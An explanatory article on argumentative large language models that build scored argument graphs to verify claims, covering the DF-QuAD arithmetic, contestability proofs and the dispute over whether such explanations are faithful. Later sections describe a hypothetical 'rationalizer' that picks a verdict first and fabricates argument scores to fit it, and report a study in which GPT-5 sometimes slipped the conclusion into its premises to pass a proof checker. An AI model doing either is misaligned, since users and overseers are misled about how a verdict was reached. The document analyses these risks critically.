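# Are AI decisions computed from argument graphs faithfully explained?

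## Decisions computed from an argument graph, and what a faithful explanation is

Argumentative large language models (ArgLLMs) are AI systems that judge whether a claim is true by building a small debate about it. A large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word, writes short arguments for and against the claim and scores each one. A fixed formula then calculates the verdict from the scores. Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2025) at Imperial College London introduced the method in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, and related systems now cover forecasting questions and treatment choices for brain tumours. The developers hold that the debate faithfully explains the verdict because the formula uses only the arguments and their scores. Critics reply that this only moves the unexplained part of the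 decision into how the model chooses the arguments and sets the scores.

Take the claim "Kepler's works were once banned in Spain". In the extended version of the paper, which Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024) published under the same title, a language model called Mixtral wrote one argument for the claim and one against it, with this outcome:

| Argument | Place in the debate | Score |
|---|---|---|
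| "Kepler's works were once banned in Spain" | the claim | 75% |
| "Kepler's works were once controversial (...)" | supports the claim | 85% |
| "Without access to precise historical records (...)" | attacks the claim | 70% |

Since 75% is above 50%, the verdict is True. In the same illustration, asking directly for an answer produced False, and so did a chain of thought, the free-text reasoning a language model writes before or with its answer.

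The three rows form an argument graph, which is a set of arguments joined by links, with the claim in question at the root. An attack links an argument to one it counts against, and a support links an argument to one it counts in favour of. Every argument has a base score between 0 and 1, which is its strength before its attackers and supporters are taken into account. Its final strength is its strength after they are taken into account. The 85% and the 70% are base scores, and the 75% is a final strength. A fixed rule that computes final strengths from the graph and the base scores is called a gradual semantics ("semantics" is this field's word for a method of evaluating arguments). An argument graph with base scores is called a quantitative bipolar argumentation framework, or QBAF, where "bipolar" means that it has both attacks and supports.

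The illustration gives the claim's final strength but not its base score, called the root score. If the example used the same rule as the paper's main experiments, working backwards gives a root score of about 0.71. The model would then have already rated the claim as fairly likely, and the two arguments together would have raised its score by about 0.04. From a neutral root score of 0.5, they would have raised it to 0.575, which is still True but by a much smaller margin.

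*A Little of That Human Touch*, a 2024 overview by Rago, one of the ArgLLM authors, traces argument graphs back to work by Phan Minh Dung in 1995, where attack was the only relation. Researchers later added support and numerical strengths, so that a graph could carry outside information such as the votes an argument had received on social media. Most of the overview concerns a different use of the graphs, in which researchers take a finished model, such as a neural network that classifies images, and extract an argument graph that describes how it works. As far as Rago knew, nobody had done this for the transformer, the design behind large language models, and he suggested that it might be simpler to put an argumentative "wrapper" around the language model. ArgLLMs are a wrapper of this sort. The graph in the Kepler example consists of text and numbers that Mixtral produced, and the verdict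 comes from those, so the graph doesn't describe what went on inside Mixtral.

### Two steps of language model, one of arithmetic

The software first prompts the model for one short argument supporting the claim and, separately, one attacking it. The prompt allows the model to return "N/A" if it has no valid and convincing argument. In the smaller setting, the graph has three arguments, counting the claim. In the larger setting, the model also writes a supporting and an attacking argument for each of the first two, which brings the total to seven.

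To score each argument, Freedman and colleagues prompt the model again, this time as an analyst, for its confidence, from 0% to 100%, that the argument makes a compelling case for or against the statement it bears on. They instruct it to consider both how accurate the argument is and how well it supports or refutes the statement, and to prefer moderate figures when in doubt. The answer becomes the argument's base score. For the root score, they tried both fixing it at 0.5 and having the model estimate it. In the original set-up, the same model writes and scores the arguments, as the summary of the method in *MArgE* (2025), a later system that combines arguments from several models, makes explicit. Freedman and colleagues did not compare the scores with human ratings. They regard the strength of an argument as "quite subjective" and expected people to differ widely over it, so they judged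 the scores by whether the verdicts were correct.

Only the last step is arithmetic. Most of these systems use a rule called DF-QuAD, which compares the combined strength of an argument's supporters with that of its attackers and raises or lowers the argument's base score according to the difference. The rule starts from the outermost arguments and works in towards the claim. If the claim's final score is above 0.5, the verdict is True, and otherwise it is False. Freedman and colleagues chose that threshold because it suited the task, and did not tune it. This step uses no language model and no randomness, so the same graph with the same scores always gives the same verdict, and a reader could check it by hand.

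In the graph-building step, the language model writes, links and scores the arguments before the formula runs. In the experiments, the models ran at a temperature of 0.7, which leaves some randomness in the choice of words, so a second run on the same claim can produce different arguments and scores.

Later systems from the same group change how the graph is built but keep the arithmetic. In *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation*, Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2026) train the models that write and score the arguments instead of using them unchanged. They also fix the root score at 0.5 and add a third verdict, Uncertain, for claims whose final score is near the middle. In *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*, Dejl, Williams and Toni (2026) use a model to build one general graph for each treatment from clinical guidelines, then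 keep only the arguments that apply to a particular patient.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

Researchers on language systems broadly agree on what "faithful" means but have had much more trouble measuring it. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separated two qualities that earlier work had often conflated: plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. An explanation can have either without the other. In their example, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation that is wrong about how the program reached it. The judge then acts on reasons that played no part in the prediction, which Jacovi and Goldberg thought might be the worst case of all.

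People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by inspecting it, because they would already need to understand how the model works. Showing that users make better decisions with explanations does not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a program that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions by trusting only the answers with highlighted words, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the program reached its answers.

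Automatic tests of faithfulness can also be unreliable. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) edited the facts that language models work from, so that two versions of a model gave the same answer for different reasons. For example, both versions would deny that Paris is the capital of France, one because the edit had made Berlin the capital and the other because it had made London the capital. They then tested whether seven published measures of faithfulness rated each version's own reason above the other's. All seven often did no better than random guessing.

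This difficulty explains much of the appeal of explanations that are faithful by construction, meaning that the system computes its output from the explanation, so the explanation must be faithful. A cash register computes the total on a receipt from the listed prices, for example, so no experiment is needed to show that the total follows from them. A chain of thought is not faithful by construction. The model writes its reasons and then its answer, but nothing in the procedure forces the answer to follow from the reasons, and experiments have found cases where it does not.

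A user who disagrees with a decision computed from an argument graph can also change an argument, a link or a score to correct it. This is called contestation. In one example from Freedman and colleagues, the system had wrongly rejected a claim. Lowering the attacking argument's score from 0.9 to 0.5, because its reasoning was fallacious, changed the verdict to True. *ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) describes a web application built around this idea, with a slider for each argument's base score.

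Whether an explanation is faithful "by construction" depends on what it is supposed to be faithful to. Dejl and colleagues, in their paper on treatment choice, call explanations drawn from QBAFs "faithful by construction" without qualification, and their comparison of methods marks argument-graph systems as having faithful explainability and plain language models as lacking it. Freedman and colleagues (2026) word the claim more carefully, saying that the prediction is faithful "to the arguments and scores determining the verdict", a property they call procedural faithfulness. That claim is hard to dispute, since the verdict does follow from the arguments and scores. Jacovi and Goldberg's definition, however, concerns the model's reasoning process. Procedural faithfulness is equivalent to faithfulness in their sense if "the model" means the formula and its inputs, but not if it includes the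 language model that supplied the inputs.

### Rudin's argument and the decision tree

Freedman and colleagues rely on Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, for the claim that a QBAF explains itself. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Rudin criticized the common practice of fitting a second model to explain a black box, meaning a model that is too complicated for anyone to follow or that its owner keeps secret. She argued that such an explanation must be wrong somewhere, because if it always matched the black box, one could use it instead. If it agrees with the black box 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, and a user who cannot tell which cases are wrong has no good reason to trust either model.

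The explanation may also give the right output for the wrong reason. Most models that predict reoffending use age and criminal history and do not explicitly use race. Race correlates with both in the data, so an explanatory model could imitate the predictions fairly well with a rule about race. A defendant who read that rule would get a false idea of how the model computed the score.

Rudin's remedy is to build models that people can read directly. One of her examples is a list of three rules, found by the CORELS algorithm, that predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anybody with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On data from Broward County, Florida, this list was about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use and that draws on more than 130 factors. Rudin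 wrote that such models "provide their own explanations, which are faithful to what the model actually computes".

Freedman and colleagues quote that line and apply it to argument graphs. They argue that a QBAF explains its output in the way that the rules of a decision tree (a branching series of questions that ends in a decision) necessarily explain the tree. The comparison is exact for the calculation, but the inputs are less alike. Rudin's rule list uses age and number of prior offences, which a clerk can look up, and her claim that simple models can match complicated ones is mainly about data with such "naturally meaningful features". The inputs to an argument graph are a language model's ratings, and in the original system the model rated sentences it had written itself.

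With Rudin's argument in mind, Jacovi and Goldberg warned that claims of "inherent interpretability" need checking like any other. Their example was attention, a component of neural networks that puts weights on different parts of the input. Some researchers had treated those weights as a built-in explanation, but later work cast doubt on whether they were faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg called strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" that will probably never be found, and proposed asking how faithful an explanation is, and for which tasks and inputs. Calling an explanation faithful "by construction" fits poorly with that proposal because it leaves no room for degrees of faithfulness.

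### The dispute

Defenders of argument graphs can say that every decision procedure starts from inputs it does not explain. A hospital's decision tree does not explain how the nurse measured the blood pressure, and nobody calls the tree unfaithful for that. Within its limits the graph is complete, because nothing can influence the verdict except through an argument or a score that the user can read, dispute and change. Free-text reasoning offers no such assurance. Critics can accept all this and still object that a blood pressure is a measurement, whereas a base score is a judgement on the very question at issue, made by the kind of opaque model whose answers needed explaining in the first place. Suppose Mixtral leaned towards True for a reason that appears in neither argument, and therefore gave the supporting argument 85% and the attacking one 70%. The formula would pass that leaning on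 to the verdict, but to the user the claim would seem to have won because its supporting argument was stronger. The ArgLLM paper faults an earlier system, which used an extra trained model to check that the reasoning supported the answer, for relying on "an external opaque model, which cannot provide any guarantees". Critics can reply that ArgLLM's scoring of arguments relies on an opaque model too.

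## What the mathematics guarantees

Both sides of this dispute accept the arithmetic of the DF-QuAD rule, which takes a few steps. Freedman and colleagues also proved two properties of the rule concerning how the verdict responds when a user changes the graph.

### The formula

DF-QuAD (short for "discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate") works on one argument at a time. It first pools the strengths of everything that attacks the argument. Each strength is a number v between 0 and 1, and the rule is:

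pooled strength = 1 − (1 − v₁) × (1 − v₂) × … × (1 − vₙ)

It pools the supporters in the same way, and an empty group counts as 0. One attacker of 0.6 gives a pool of 0.6, two attackers of 0.5 give 0.75, and ten attackers of 0.2 give about 0.89. Many weak arguments can therefore match one strong argument, but the pool never exceeds 1.

The rule then compares the pooled support, s, with the pooled attack, a, and adjusts the argument's base score, b:

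- If s equals a, the final strength is b.
- If s is larger, the final strength is b + (1 − b) × (s − a).
- If a is larger, the final strength is b − b × (a − s).

Support moves the score part of the way towards 1, and attack moves it part of the way towards 0. The difference between the pooled support and the pooled attack determines how far it moves.

Suppose the root score is a neutral 0.5, and the claim has one supporter with score s = 0.7 and one attacker with score a = 0.6. The claim's final strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.6) = 0.55, so the verdict is True. With a neutral root and one argument on each side, which is the smaller ArgLLM setting, the final strength is always 0.5 + 0.5 × (s − a). The verdict is therefore True if the model scored the supporter higher than the attacker, and False otherwise, including ties.

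The calculation has more steps when the arguments have arguments of their own. In the next example, the supporter has a base score of 0.8 and the attacker 0.7, which on their own would again give 0.55. But there is also an objection to the supporter, with a base score of 0.5, and a reason in favour of the attacker, with a base score of 0.4.

| Argument | Base score | Calculation | Final strength |
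|---|---|---|---|
| Objection to the supporter | 0.5 | nothing bears on it | 0.5 |
| Supporter of the claim | 0.8 | 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Reason for the attacker | 0.4 | nothing bears on it | 0.4 |
| Attacker of the claim | 0.7 | 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 | 0.82 |
| The claim | 0.5 | 0.5 − 0.5 × (0.82 − 0.4) | 0.29 |

The claim's score falls from 0.55 to 0.29, and the verdict changes from True to False. A reader can see which arguments caused the change and by how much.

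### Two proved properties

The two properties depend on whether an argument counts for or against the claim, however far away it is. Freedman and colleagues call an argument "pro" if the path from it to the claim contains an even number of attacks, and "con" if the number is odd. A supporter is pro because its path has no attacks, and an objection to an attacker is pro because its path has two. In the table above, the supporter is pro and the other three arguments are con.

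Under the first property, base score contestability, if a user changes only the base score of one argument, raising it cannot lower the claim's final strength for a pro argument or increase it for a con argument. Under the second property, argument relation contestability, adding a pro argument cannot weaken the claim, and adding a con argument cannot strengthen it.

The proof follows the change along the path to the claim. Raising an argument's base score cannot lower its own final strength. If that argument supports another, the second argument's strength cannot fall, and if it attacks another, the second argument's strength cannot rise. Each attack on the path therefore reverses the direction of the change and each support preserves it, so after an even number of attacks the change reaches the claim in its original direction. Adding an argument needs almost no further proof, because a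 new argument with a base score of 0 has no effect, and adding it with a higher score is the same as raising its score from 0.

The proof needs the graph to be a tree, with no loops and exactly one path from each argument to the claim. ArgLLMs build their graphs this way. The proof also needs every other score to stay fixed. If the software had the language model rescore the remaining arguments after a user's edit, the properties would no longer apply to the result.

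Both properties concern the direction of a change, and neither promises that the verdict will change. The two-level example shows how wide the gap can be. Suppose a user thinks the False verdict is wrong and tries to correct it by changing one score:

- Setting the objection to the supporter to 0 brings the claim to 0.49.
- Setting the reason for the attacker to 0 brings it to 0.35.
- Raising the supporter's base score to 1 brings it to 0.34.
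- Lowering the attacker's base score to 0 brings it to exactly 0.5, because the attacker still gets a strength of 0.4 from the reason in its favour.

The theorem guarantees only that none of these changes can weaken the claim. Each of them strengthens it, but a True verdict requires more than 0.5, so the verdict stays False. To make it True, the user would have to change two of these scores, raise the root score above about 0.86, or delete the attacker. Deleting the attacker also removes its supporting reason, which raises the claim to 0.7. A user moving a slider might not expect that setting an argument's score to 0 differs from deleting it.

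In Freedman and colleagues' contestation example, lowering the fallacious attacker's base score from 0.9 to 0.5 was enough to correct the verdict from False to True. If the root score was neutral and the graph had just one argument on each side, the supporter's score must have been above 0.5 and no higher than 0.9. If the supporter's score had been 0.4, the same correction would still have raised the claim's strength by 0.2, but the verdict would have stayed False. In another of their examples, a user changes the verdict from False to True by adding a supporting argument.

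The user was right in the first example, but the change from 0.9 to 0.5 would have had the same effect if the user had been wrong and the attacking argument sound. Contestability lets people change the verdict, but whether their changes improve it depends on who makes them.

### Changes that have no effect

Both properties use weak inequalities, so they guarantee only that the claim "does not fall" or "does not rise". The introduction to the ArgLLM paper contains a stronger claim, that modifying the graph "will have a measurable effect on the output". This is usually true under DF-QuAD, but not always.

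Suppose a claim has a neutral root score of 0.5, one supporter scored at 0.6, and two attackers that the model scored at 1 each. The pooled attack is 1, so the claim's final strength is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3. If a user decides that one attacker is nonsense and sets its score to 0, the other still gives a pooled attack of 1, so the claim's strength stays at 0.3.

*Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Graphs* (Kampik, Potyka and colleagues, 2024) gives an even simpler example of the same kind. Two attackers of strength 1 lower a claim's strength from 0.5 to 0, and deleting just one of them leaves it at 0.

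Something similar can happen in the seven-argument graphs that ArgLLMs build, where no argument has more than one attacker. If the model scores an argument at 1 and its supporter is stronger than its attacker, the argument stays at 1, and small changes in the strength of the supporter or attacker don't affect the arguments further up the graph.

These cases all depend on scores of exactly 0 or 1. If every base score is strictly between 0 and 1, every final strength is too, no pool reaches 1, and any change in the inputs to a step of the calculation changes its output. DF-QuAD then satisfies the strict versions of both properties, in which the claim's strength must rise or fall. The scoring prompt encourages moderate figures but permits 0% and 100%, so the exceptions can occur. A developer could rule them out by restricting scores to between, say, 0.01 and 0.99. The effect of a change might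 still be too small for a user to notice.

### A second formula

Freedman and colleagues also tested a different gradual semantics, the quadratic energy model, which Nico Potyka proposed in 2018. An argument's energy, E, is the total strength of its supporters minus the total strength of its attackers. The model moves the argument's base score a fraction h = E² ÷ (1 + E²) of the way to 1 if E is positive, or to 0 if E is negative.

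Because the strengths add up without a limit, one strong attacker cannot mask the effect of another. In the example with two attackers of 1 and a supporter of 0.6, the energy is −1.4 and the claim's final strength is about 0.17. Setting one attacker to 0 changes the energy to −0.4 and the final strength to about 0.43. The verdict is still False, but the user's change has clearly raised the claim's strength.

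The ArgLLM paper states that quadratic energy satisfies the strict versions of both contestability properties as long as the claim's strength is not already 1. This is slightly too strong, because under quadratic energy an argument with a base score of 0 and more attack than support has a final strength of 0. Strengthening its attackers further changes neither its strength nor the strength of any argument above it. As with DF-QuAD, the strict properties hold without exception only if no argument has a base score of 0 or 1.

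Quadratic energy reacts much less than DF-QuAD to small differences, because squaring a small number makes it smaller. With a supporter of 0.7 and an attacker of 0.6, it gives the claim 0.505 instead of 0.55. It gives about 0.495 instead of 0.29 in the two-level example. Both formulas return False in that example, but a reader who took the final strength as a degree of confidence would get very different impressions.

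The two formulas can also disagree about the verdict. Suppose a claim with a neutral root score has one supporter of 0.9 and two attackers of 0.6. DF-QuAD pools the attackers to 0.84, which is less than 0.9, so the claim ends at 0.53 and the verdict is True. Quadratic energy adds the attackers to get 1.2, which is more than 0.9, so the claim ends at about 0.46 and the verdict is False. The graph doesn't show which formula is right. That depends on whether two fairly good objections outweigh one very good reason, and people could reasonably disagree.

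The choice between DF-QuAD and quadratic energy made little difference in the ArgLLM experiments. With a neutral root score and one argument on each side, the two formulas must agree, because both return True exactly when the supporting argument is stronger. Their reported accuracies in this setting are identical for every model and dataset. In the other settings, their accuracies differed by at most five percentage points, and usually by one or none. Freedman and colleagues judged quadratic energy slightly worse overall and kept DF-QuAD for their main results.

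### What follows from the proofs

The graph, the scores, the formula and the 0.5 threshold together determine the verdict, so anyone who has all four can recompute it. Yin, Potyka and colleagues (2025), in *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation*, note that if a graph has no loops, the calculation takes time proportional to the graph's size, because it needs only one pass from the outermost arguments to the claim. In graphs with loops, the strengths may never settle on a value, and the literature contains examples of this. ArgLLM graphs have no loops, so they avoid this problem.

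With this guarantee, an auditor who has a stored graph could check whether somebody had altered the verdict afterwards. A user can also work out exactly which changes would change the verdict, as in the two-level example above, without rerunning the language model. A chain of thought allows neither, because its answer need not follow from its reasons.

The guarantee does not cover where the graph came from. With one argument on each side and a neutral root, whoever sets the scores can produce any final strength t by making the supporter's score exceed the attacker's by 2t − 1. To get 0.8, for example, they could choose 0.9 and 0.3, or 0.7 and 0.1. A graph whose scores led to the verdict can be identical to one whose scores somebody chose to fit the verdict, and the recomputation succeeds for both. Critics can therefore object that the unexplained step has only moved into the building of the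 graph.

Yin and colleagues have built a tool for this kind of backwards calculation. It uses graphs in which each argument has a base score and each link has a weight. A user specifies the final strength the claim should have. An algorithm then repeatedly calculates how sensitive the claim's strength is to each weight and raises or lowers the weights accordingly, until the claim reaches the specified strength. They tested the algorithm on artificial graphs that imitated film recommenders and small neural networks, and report that it reached the desired strengths effectively and scaled well to large graphs.

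This is sensible for a film recommender, because the weights represent a viewer's preferences and the viewer knows which films they like. For a factual claim, the same procedure would produce a graph that computes the answer somebody wanted. The graph would still describe the calculation exactly, but it would not be evidence that the answer was true.

### Graphs too large to read

The guarantee is useful to people only if they can read the graph. A graph with three or seven arguments is easy to read. But if every argument gets one supporter and one attacker, each new layer roughly doubles the graph's size, and a graph with five layers below the claim has 63 arguments. Freedman and colleagues suggest extracting shorter explanations from large graphs, so that users can "manually check only the most significant components". One way is to score each argument's contribution to the verdict and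 show only the arguments that contribute most.

Kampik and colleagues studied four ways of calculating such a number:

- Removal deletes the argument and measures how much the claim's final strength changes.
- Intrinsic removal does the same, but first cuts off everything that attacks or supports the argument, so that it counts only with its own base score.
- The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players, averages the effect of adding the argument to every possible selection of the others.
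- The gradient measures how fast the claim's strength changes when the argument's base score changes very slightly.

They compare the four on a graph with three arguments, each with a base score of 0.5. One argument attacks the claim, and another supports the attacker. Under DF-QuAD, the attacker rises to 0.75 and the claim falls by 0.375, from 0.5 to 0.125.

| Method | Contribution of the attacker | Contribution of the attacker's supporter |
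|---|---|---|
| Removal | −0.375 | −0.125 |
| Intrinsic removal | −0.25 | −0.125 |
| Shapley value | −0.3125 | −0.0625 |
| Gradient | −0.25 | −0.25 |

The attacker matters three times as much as its supporter when measured by removal and five times as much by the Shapley value, but the two matter equally by the gradient. All three figures are correct because each method measures something different. But a user who sees only one column will get a picture of this small graph that depends on the method used.

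To compare the methods in general, Kampik and colleagues wrote down principles that one might expect a contribution score to satisfy, and checked each method against them under five gradual semantics. These are the results for DF-QuAD:

| Principle | Removal | Intrinsic removal | Shapley value | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution existence: if the claim's strength has changed from its base score, at least one argument has a contribution other than 0 | No | No | Yes | No |
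| Quantitative contribution existence: the contributions add up to that change | No | No | Yes | No |
| Directionality: an argument with no path to the claim contributes 0 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Local faithfulness: the sign of a contribution matches the effect of a slight change in the argument's base score | No | No | No | Yes |
| Counterfactuality: the sign of a contribution matches the effect of deleting the argument | Yes | No | No | No |

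No method satisfies all five. Under quadratic energy, the results are the same except that all four methods satisfy contribution existence. "Faithfulness" is narrower in this table than in Jacovi and Goldberg's definition. It concerns whether a contribution score correctly predicts the effect of small changes to the graph, and has nothing to do with the language model.

The case of the two attackers of strength 1 shows why contribution existence matters. Together they lower the claim from 0.5 to 0, but deleting either one leaves it at 0, so removal gives each a contribution of 0, as does the gradient. A summary based on either method would show that the claim had lost all its strength and that no argument was responsible. The Shapley value divides the loss equally, giving each attacker −0.25.

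Meeting that principle does not always make a summary useful. Kampik and colleagues also considered a claim with up to twenty supporters of strength 1 under quadratic energy, where every method meets the principle. With ten supporters, the Shapley value still gives each of them about 0.05, while removal and the gradient give each a value too close to 0 to see on the paper's plot.

Sometimes no contribution score can satisfy both counterfactuality and local faithfulness. In one of Kampik and colleagues' graphs, a single argument supports one of the claim's supporters and two of its attackers. Deleting the argument strengthens the claim, so by counterfactuality its contribution should be negative. But once the argument's base score is past 0.5, raising it further also strengthens the claim, so by local faithfulness its contribution should be positive. This cannot happen in an ArgLLM tree, because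 each argument has only one path to the claim and the monotonic behaviour behind the contestability proofs applies. In such a tree, the four methods can never give an argument's contribution opposite signs, though the sizes they give can still differ.

The four methods rank the arguments differently in a more realistic example, a graph that explains a film's rating on the review site Rotten Tomatoes. The quality of the acting and the directing support the film, the writing counts against it, and two individual actors support the acting. Under all four methods, only the writing counts against the film. Removal ranks the acting as the most important argument (0.051) and the writing as the least (−0.004). The gradient ranks the writing first (−0.21), ahead of the acting (0.176). The Shapley value puts the directing second among the arguments in the film's favour, whereas removal puts one of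 the actors second. A summary showing only the most important argument would therefore show the acting if it used removal and the writing if it used the gradient.

DF-QuAD computes the verdict from the whole graph, so the guarantee does not extend to a summary of it. A summary can leave out what mattered, as can the explanations of black boxes that Rudin criticized, which come from a separate calculation. But a reader who doubts the summary can test it against the full graph by deleting an argument or changing a score and recomputing the verdict. With 63 arguments, software can do this almost instantly, but the reader still has to decide which ones to question.

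## The objection that the unexplained step has moved

An argument-graph system works in two steps. A language model turns the claim into a graph, and a formula turns the graph into a verdict. Writing x for the claim, G for the graph-building step and F for the formula:

verdict = F(G(x))

The user sees G(x), the graph that the model passes to the formula F. Anyone can redo the arithmetic from this graph, so it fully explains F, but it doesn't explain G, the step in which the model produces the graph. For example, a graph with a supporter at 0.7 and an attacker at 0.6 doesn't show why the model wrote those two arguments or chose those numbers. Both sides of the dispute agree on this but disagree about how much it matters.

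The formula uses only the links and the scores, never the wording of the arguments. If somebody replaced "Kepler's works were once controversial" with a sentence about the weather and kept the score at 85%, the verdict would still be True. The words affect the verdict only through the scores that the model gives them, and that scoring is part of G. Yet most users will read the words as the explanation.

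In some systems, a language model also takes the last step. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (Han, Xiong and Ma, 2026) divides the work into four stages: constructing the arguments and the links between them, assessing them, applying a formal rule, and deciding. In ArgLLMs, the last two stages are arithmetic. Qlt-Arg, one of Han and colleagues' systems, applies a formal rule to find which pieces of retrieved evidence withstand the attacks on them. It then gives all the evidence, with that result attached, to a language model, which answers the question. Qlt-Arg's verdict is not F(G(x)), so the graph does not guarantee a faithful explanation.

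### A system that decides first

The core of the objection has a short proof. Imagine a system, a "rationalizer", that settles on a verdict before it writes any arguments. For each claim it picks a number t between 0 and 1 by any method whatever, such as careful reasoning, a prejudice or a coin toss. It then writes one supporting argument with a base score of t and one attacking argument with a base score of 1 − t, and leaves the root score at 0.5. For a graph of this shape, DF-QuAD adds half the difference between the two scores to 0.5, which gives:

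0.5 + 0.5 × (t − (1 − t)) = t

The formula returns the number the system started with. For t = 0.9, the graph shows 0.9 and 0.1, and for t = 0.3 it shows 0.3 and 0.7.

The mathematical guarantee holds in full for the rationalizer. A user can recompute its verdict from the graph. Both contestability properties hold, because they follow from the formula for any tree it receives. Lowering the supporter from 0.9 to 0.1 changes the verdict to False, as the user would expect. The graph is faithful by construction in the same sense as an ArgLLM's, although the arguments played no part in the decision.

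Since t can come from anywhere, any black box can become an argument-graph system without changing its outputs. For example, a developer could take the risk score from COMPAS, the proprietary tool that Rudin criticized, rescale it to lie between 0 and 1, have a language model write a sentence on each side, and attach the two scores. The result would count as faithful by construction, and nobody would know any more about how COMPAS works. Larger graphs do not prevent this, because the system can score the outer arguments at 0. Estimating the root score does not prevent it either, because the system can set that score to t and give the two arguments equal scores. Under quadratic energy, one argument on each side can only bring the claim to between 0.25 and 0.75, which still allows either verdict.

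This proves only that the guarantee allows such behavior, not that language models behave this way. The ArgLLM results count against the purest version. A pure rationalizer would give scores that add up to 1, but Mixtral's scores in the Kepler example were 0.85 and 0.70. If the scores merely restated the model's direct answers, the graph's verdicts would also be as accurate as those answers. In the three-argument graphs with a neutral root, the verdicts were less accurate in 21 of the 22 comparisons by Freedman and colleagues.

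A milder version is harder to rule out. ArgLLMs score each argument in a separate prompt, but the model can favour one side without coordinating the two scores. If it leans towards thinking the claim true, it may rate the case for it as compelling and the case against it as weak, even though the two prompts share only the claim. Suppose this leaning adds 0.1 to the score of the argument on the favoured side and takes 0.1 from the other. Two arguments that both deserve 0.7 then get 0.8 and 0.6, and the claim ends at 0.6 instead of 0.5. A leaning of that size would reverse the outcome whenever the argument on the other side was better by less than 0.2, and the graph would still look ordinary.

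Researchers have found something close to outright rationalization in a related field, where a language model translates a word problem into formal logic and a proof checker verifies the proof but not the translation. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) found in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* that GPT-5 sometimes added the conclusion to the premises when it had to prove a result from premises it had already fixed. They found no systematic cheating when it wrote the premises and proof in one pass.

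### Where the choice can enter

The model chooses which arguments to put in the graph, how to link them, and what scores to give them, and any of these choices can decide the verdict. Suppose a claim with a neutral root has a supporter at 0.7 and an attacker at 0.6, so it ends at 0.55. Each row below changes one thing about that graph.

| Choice by the model | Claim's final strength | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
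| None (the original graph) | 0.55 | True |
| Leaves out the supporter | 0.20 | False |
| Writes a second attacker, also at 0.6 | 0.43 | False |
| Links the supporter as an attacker | 0.06 | False |
| Scores the supporter at 0.5 | 0.45 | False |

Omissions are the hardest of these for a user to notice. If the model in an ArgLLM returns "N/A" instead of an attacker, a supporter with any score above 0 makes the verdict True. Even a score of 0.05 brings the claim to 0.525. A user can see a strange score and object to it, but can add a missing argument only if they already know it.

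The trained system Freedman and colleagues presented in 2026 lets the model write as many arguments as it thinks correct, so the number of arguments is also a choice. The system returns True if the claim's final strength is two thirds or more and False if it is one third or less. With one supporter and one attacker, both at 0.6, the claim stays at 0.5 and the verdict is Uncertain. If the model spreads the same supporting case over three sentences, each scored at 0.6, the claim reaches 0.668 and the verdict is True. The prompt asks for "unique" arguments, but the model decides whether two sentences make the same point.

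Han and colleagues narrow this choice in Qnt-Arg, a system for judging debates that writes one argument on behalf of each selected speaker in the transcript. The model can't drop any of these speakers from the graph, but it still words the arguments and may add reasons of its own.

Links are simpler in ArgLLMs, because the software prompts the model for a supporting argument and records whatever it returns as support. The label can still be wrong. The attacker in the Kepler example begins "Without access to precise historical records", which sounds more like a reason to suspend judgement than to think the claim false. Systems that work out links from existing text have to classify them, and they make mistakes. Cakar and Kristensson (2025), in *The Argument is the Explanation*, trained models to label pairs of statements from short argumentative texts as support, attack or neither. Their best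 model, a version of GPT-4.1, had an average F1 score of 0.81 (F1 counts both missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect). About a quarter of the pairs it labelled as attacks were not attacks.

ArgLLM's scores combine two judgements in one number, so a score of 0.3 could mean that the argument is false or that it is irrelevant. Han and colleagues tested a version of Qnt-Arg that separates the two, using the argument's validity as its base score and the link's validity as the link's weight. A user who disagrees can then see which judgement to dispute. When the model also estimates the root score, its direct judgement of the claim can enter the graph without any argument.

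### Decision trees do not explain their inputs either

The reply that no decision tree explains its inputs is good when the inputs resemble independent measurements, as a blood pressure reading does. A nurse can take the reading without considering what the tree will recommend, a second nurse can repeat it, and an agreed scale lets people show that the first reading was wrong.

ArgLLM base scores meet these conditions poorly. The scoring prompt contains the statement that the argument supports or attacks, and in the smaller graphs that statement is the claim itself. A model can hardly judge whether an argument makes a compelling case for a claim without also judging the claim. In the larger graphs, the prompt for each of the four outermost arguments contains the argument above it instead of the claim, which separates the score from the verdict a little more.

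A second model can score the same arguments, but there is no agreed scale to settle a disagreement between the two. Freedman and colleagues (2026) assume no single correct strength for an argument, and they checked their scores indirectly by testing whether paraphrases of an argument got similar scores and whether stronger arguments got higher ones. Training can also make the scores less accurate as measurements, since rewarding a scorer only for correct final verdicts does not train it to rate each argument on its merits. The problem is greater for moral questions, because there the score represents how much a value ought to count.

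The treatment system by Dejl and colleagues comes much closer to the decision tree, because its model writes and scores the arguments before it has seen any patient. The model therefore cannot choose scores to rationalize a decision about a particular patient. A corrected score also applies to every later patient the argument covers, which makes a persistent bias easier to find and remove.

A model still has to turn the description of the patient into the parameters that determine which arguments apply, so some of the choice happens in that step. In one of Dejl and colleagues' examples, the description mentions an 85-year-old man with a tumour in the thalamus, deep in the brain, and the model records that surgeons cannot safely remove it. The description doesn't state this. The inference is reasonable, but it removes both arguments for surgery from the graph.

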